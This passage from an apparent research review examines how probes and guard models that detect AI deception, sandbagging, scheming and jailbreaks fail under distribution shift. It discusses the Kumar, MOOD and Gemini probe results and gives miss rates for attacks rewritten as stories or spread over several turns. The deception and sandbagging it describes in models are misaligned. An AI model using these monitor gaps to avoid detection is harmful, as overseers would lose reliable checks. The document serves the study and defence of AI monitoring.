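Kumar found similar reversals in Gemma 3. Across 24 tests on three datasets, the average AUROC was 0.52, with 11 results below 0.5 and a low of 0.147. Kumar attributes the failures to the model representing different kinds of deception in different ways. However, the individual results for the two largest models average 0.575 and 0.418, while a later summary in the paper gives 0.711 and 0.602 for what should be the same tests.

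An AUROC below 0.5 means that the relation between the label and the feature a probe uses has reversed, so that the feature is more common among honest responses than deceptive ones in the new data. The five reversed results have an average AUROC of 0.208. By the earlier formula, an AUROC that low would require a feature that is 58 percentage points more common among honest responses.

This does not prove that the correct label changed for any response. The roleplaying data contain free-form conversations and the sandbagging data contain multiple-choice answers, so the two may share almost no inputs. A probe could have learned a feature of format or style that happened to accompany deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, as in the earlier example of harmful requests that switch languages. Training one probe on both datasets would help distinguish between these explanations. If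 it worked well on both, there would be a consistent relation between activations and labels that the original probes failed to learn.

Reversing the scores would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84. An operator can't know whether to reverse them without labelled examples from the new dataset, because reversal would make a probe worse if its scores were already in the right order.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses that the five smaller models read, and the labels describe whether the larger model was deceptive. A model that reads another model's lie may have no deceptive state for a probe to detect. The post's results are therefore good evidence that these probes do not transfer, but weak evidence about how well probes detect a model's own lies.

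### Ambiguous labels

It can also be unclear whether a response is deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Whether a response should be labelled as strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from the text.

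In one example from MASK, the prompt makes the model a secret agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and added stage directions about its posture and racing pulse. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It kept claiming to be Qwen even when they tried to make it drop the role. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini's claim was false but sincere, and labelling it a lie would train a probe on an incorrect label.

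These ambiguities can lead to real concept shift. Suppose a developer labels every false statement in a roleplay as deceptive, then uses the classifier on a service for writing fiction. The operator wants to let characters lie to each other, so the same response now has a different correct label. Relabelling can correct this once the operator decides which falsehoods count as deception.

Probes trained to detect dishonesty can fail to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then applied them to models that another team had trained to sandbag. The probes gave one model, Cedar, high deception scores across many tests, but in tic-tac-toe the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it made deliberate mistakes. Another model,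 Oak, scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had received the password that stopped it from sandbagging.

The Oak result could mean that the probes missed deception, or that there was none to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to respond to a trigger may have learned only a reflex, without trying to mislead anyone. Detecting the poor performance would still be useful in that case, so developers need to decide whether a probe is meant to detect an intention to mislead or a bad outcome before they can say that it has failed.

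### Failures outside the training data

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how guard models handle kinds of failure missing from their training data. Existing guard models may already have been trained on most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They instructed a language model to write responses with different levels of harm, and another model scored the responses. They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure they had left out of the training set. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

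They also added out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is compared with safe training conversations. One used perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. The other used the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations *z* and the average μ of the safe ones:

√[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

Because of the covariance matrix Σ, a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where safe conversations vary little.

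The final score was the guard's score plus a multiple of the detector's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, recall was as follows:

| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
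|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The averages in the last row are lower than the published averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which include the familiar conversations. Without those conversations, the gain is slightly larger, at 7.9 percentage points, and jailbreaks account for over 40% of it. For lies about tools and for insecure code, even the combined system caught less than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

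MOOD mainly shows missing coverage, since the training data contain no examples of the property that makes each new failure unsafe. In the running example, an out-of-distribution detector could catch the new scam because it was absent from the classifier's training data. Blocking every scam message would reduce the error rate from 0.170 to 0.080. Like the monitors described earlier, the detector would miss the policy revision in Stage 2.

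An unusual conversation can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8%, and the guard with only the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. A few labelled conversations can therefore correct a known gap, but the operator still has to find each gap.

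Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would make the detectors unnecessary. They trained each guard on six of the seven new failures and tested it on the remaining one. To distinguish the benefit of variety from the benefit of training on a similar failure, they compared each guard with a group of guards that were each trained on only one of the six. Varied training clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the other failures.

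### Shifts met by Google's probes

The Gemini probes described at the start detect users who seek help with cyberattacks, so their results do not show whether a probe can detect a model's own misbehaviour. They do show what can happen when a probe is used on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested them on very long prompts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story.

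The main improvement for long prompts was to change how the probe combines scores from different tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt, and those tokens each score 5 while all the others score −1. The average over the whole prompt is −0.994, so the request has almost no effect. If the probe instead averages every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, the score is 5.

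The probe they selected uses such windows and a small neural network that gives some tokens more weight. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier:

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
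| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The selected probe was trained on short prompts and synthetic conversations, but no long prompts. Training a similar probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error (2.38% compared with 2.64%) but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new probe still missed over a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

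The new probe handles this covariate shift by preserving information that averaging removes. This is a kind of feature mapping, but unlike alignment, it isn't designed to make source and deployment data look the same.

Rewriting an attack as a story could change its correct label, because the new version might no longer ask for anything harmful. Kramár and colleagues therefore used another model to check that the responses to the rewritten prompts were harmful. Without this check, they might have counted some correct decisions about harmless stories as misses.

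### Remedies when true examples are rare

Reweighting a staged dataset cannot add the spontaneous lies it lacks. Even if the dataset contains a few similar lies, the developer needs some real examples of spontaneous lies to estimate how much weight to give the similar ones.

Aligning the features of staged and deployment responses has a different problem. Staged datasets often contain equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, but perhaps only 1% of responses in deployment are deceptive. By the earlier argument about label shares, if a feature mapping made the two distributions identical, any classifier using those features would have error rates on staged and deployment responses that add up to at least 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. Training on data with the same share of honest responses in both settings would avoid this problem, but the developer would need deployment labels to select that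 data.

Developers can also make the staged data more varied. Kumar added four speaking styles, including pirate and robotic, to the training data and tested the probe on four other styles. For probes on the same layer of the largest model, average AUROC on the test styles rose from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar describes the result as recovery from an earlier average of 0.485, which came from a probe on a different layer. The added examples were still instructed lies, so the improvement does not show that the probe could detect spontaneous ones.

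A developer can start relabelling with the staged data, by checking whether each answer is false instead of assuming that the model obeyed the prompt. Truthful answers to "lie" prompts would then count as honest, and a probe could no longer get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. This correction takes little work for factual questions, but the data would still contain no lies that the model told without being instructed to.

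Developers need new examples for those. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, random sampling would take about 100,000 responses to collect 100 lies. If an incentive raised the rate to Gemini's 9.38%, it would take about 1,070. The higher rate also makes a language model judge's flags more reliable. Suppose the judge flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest responses. About 65% of the responses it flags in the incentivised sample would be lies, compared with under 2% in the random sample.

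People would still need to check the judge's labels, including some responses that it marked honest. A model's written reasoning can help when it contains an explicit plan to deceive. But Smith and colleagues warn that labelling based only on such statements would mark every deceptive response without one as honest. Probes that predict a classifier's own errors, such as RCV, also depend on these labels.

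With 100 confirmed lies, a developer could estimate a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The scenarios should resemble the tasks the model will perform after deployment, since a change of task often worsens a classifier's performance more than a change in how the lies were produced. The estimate would still apply only to lies told under the chosen incentives, and a model may lie for other reasons in deployment.
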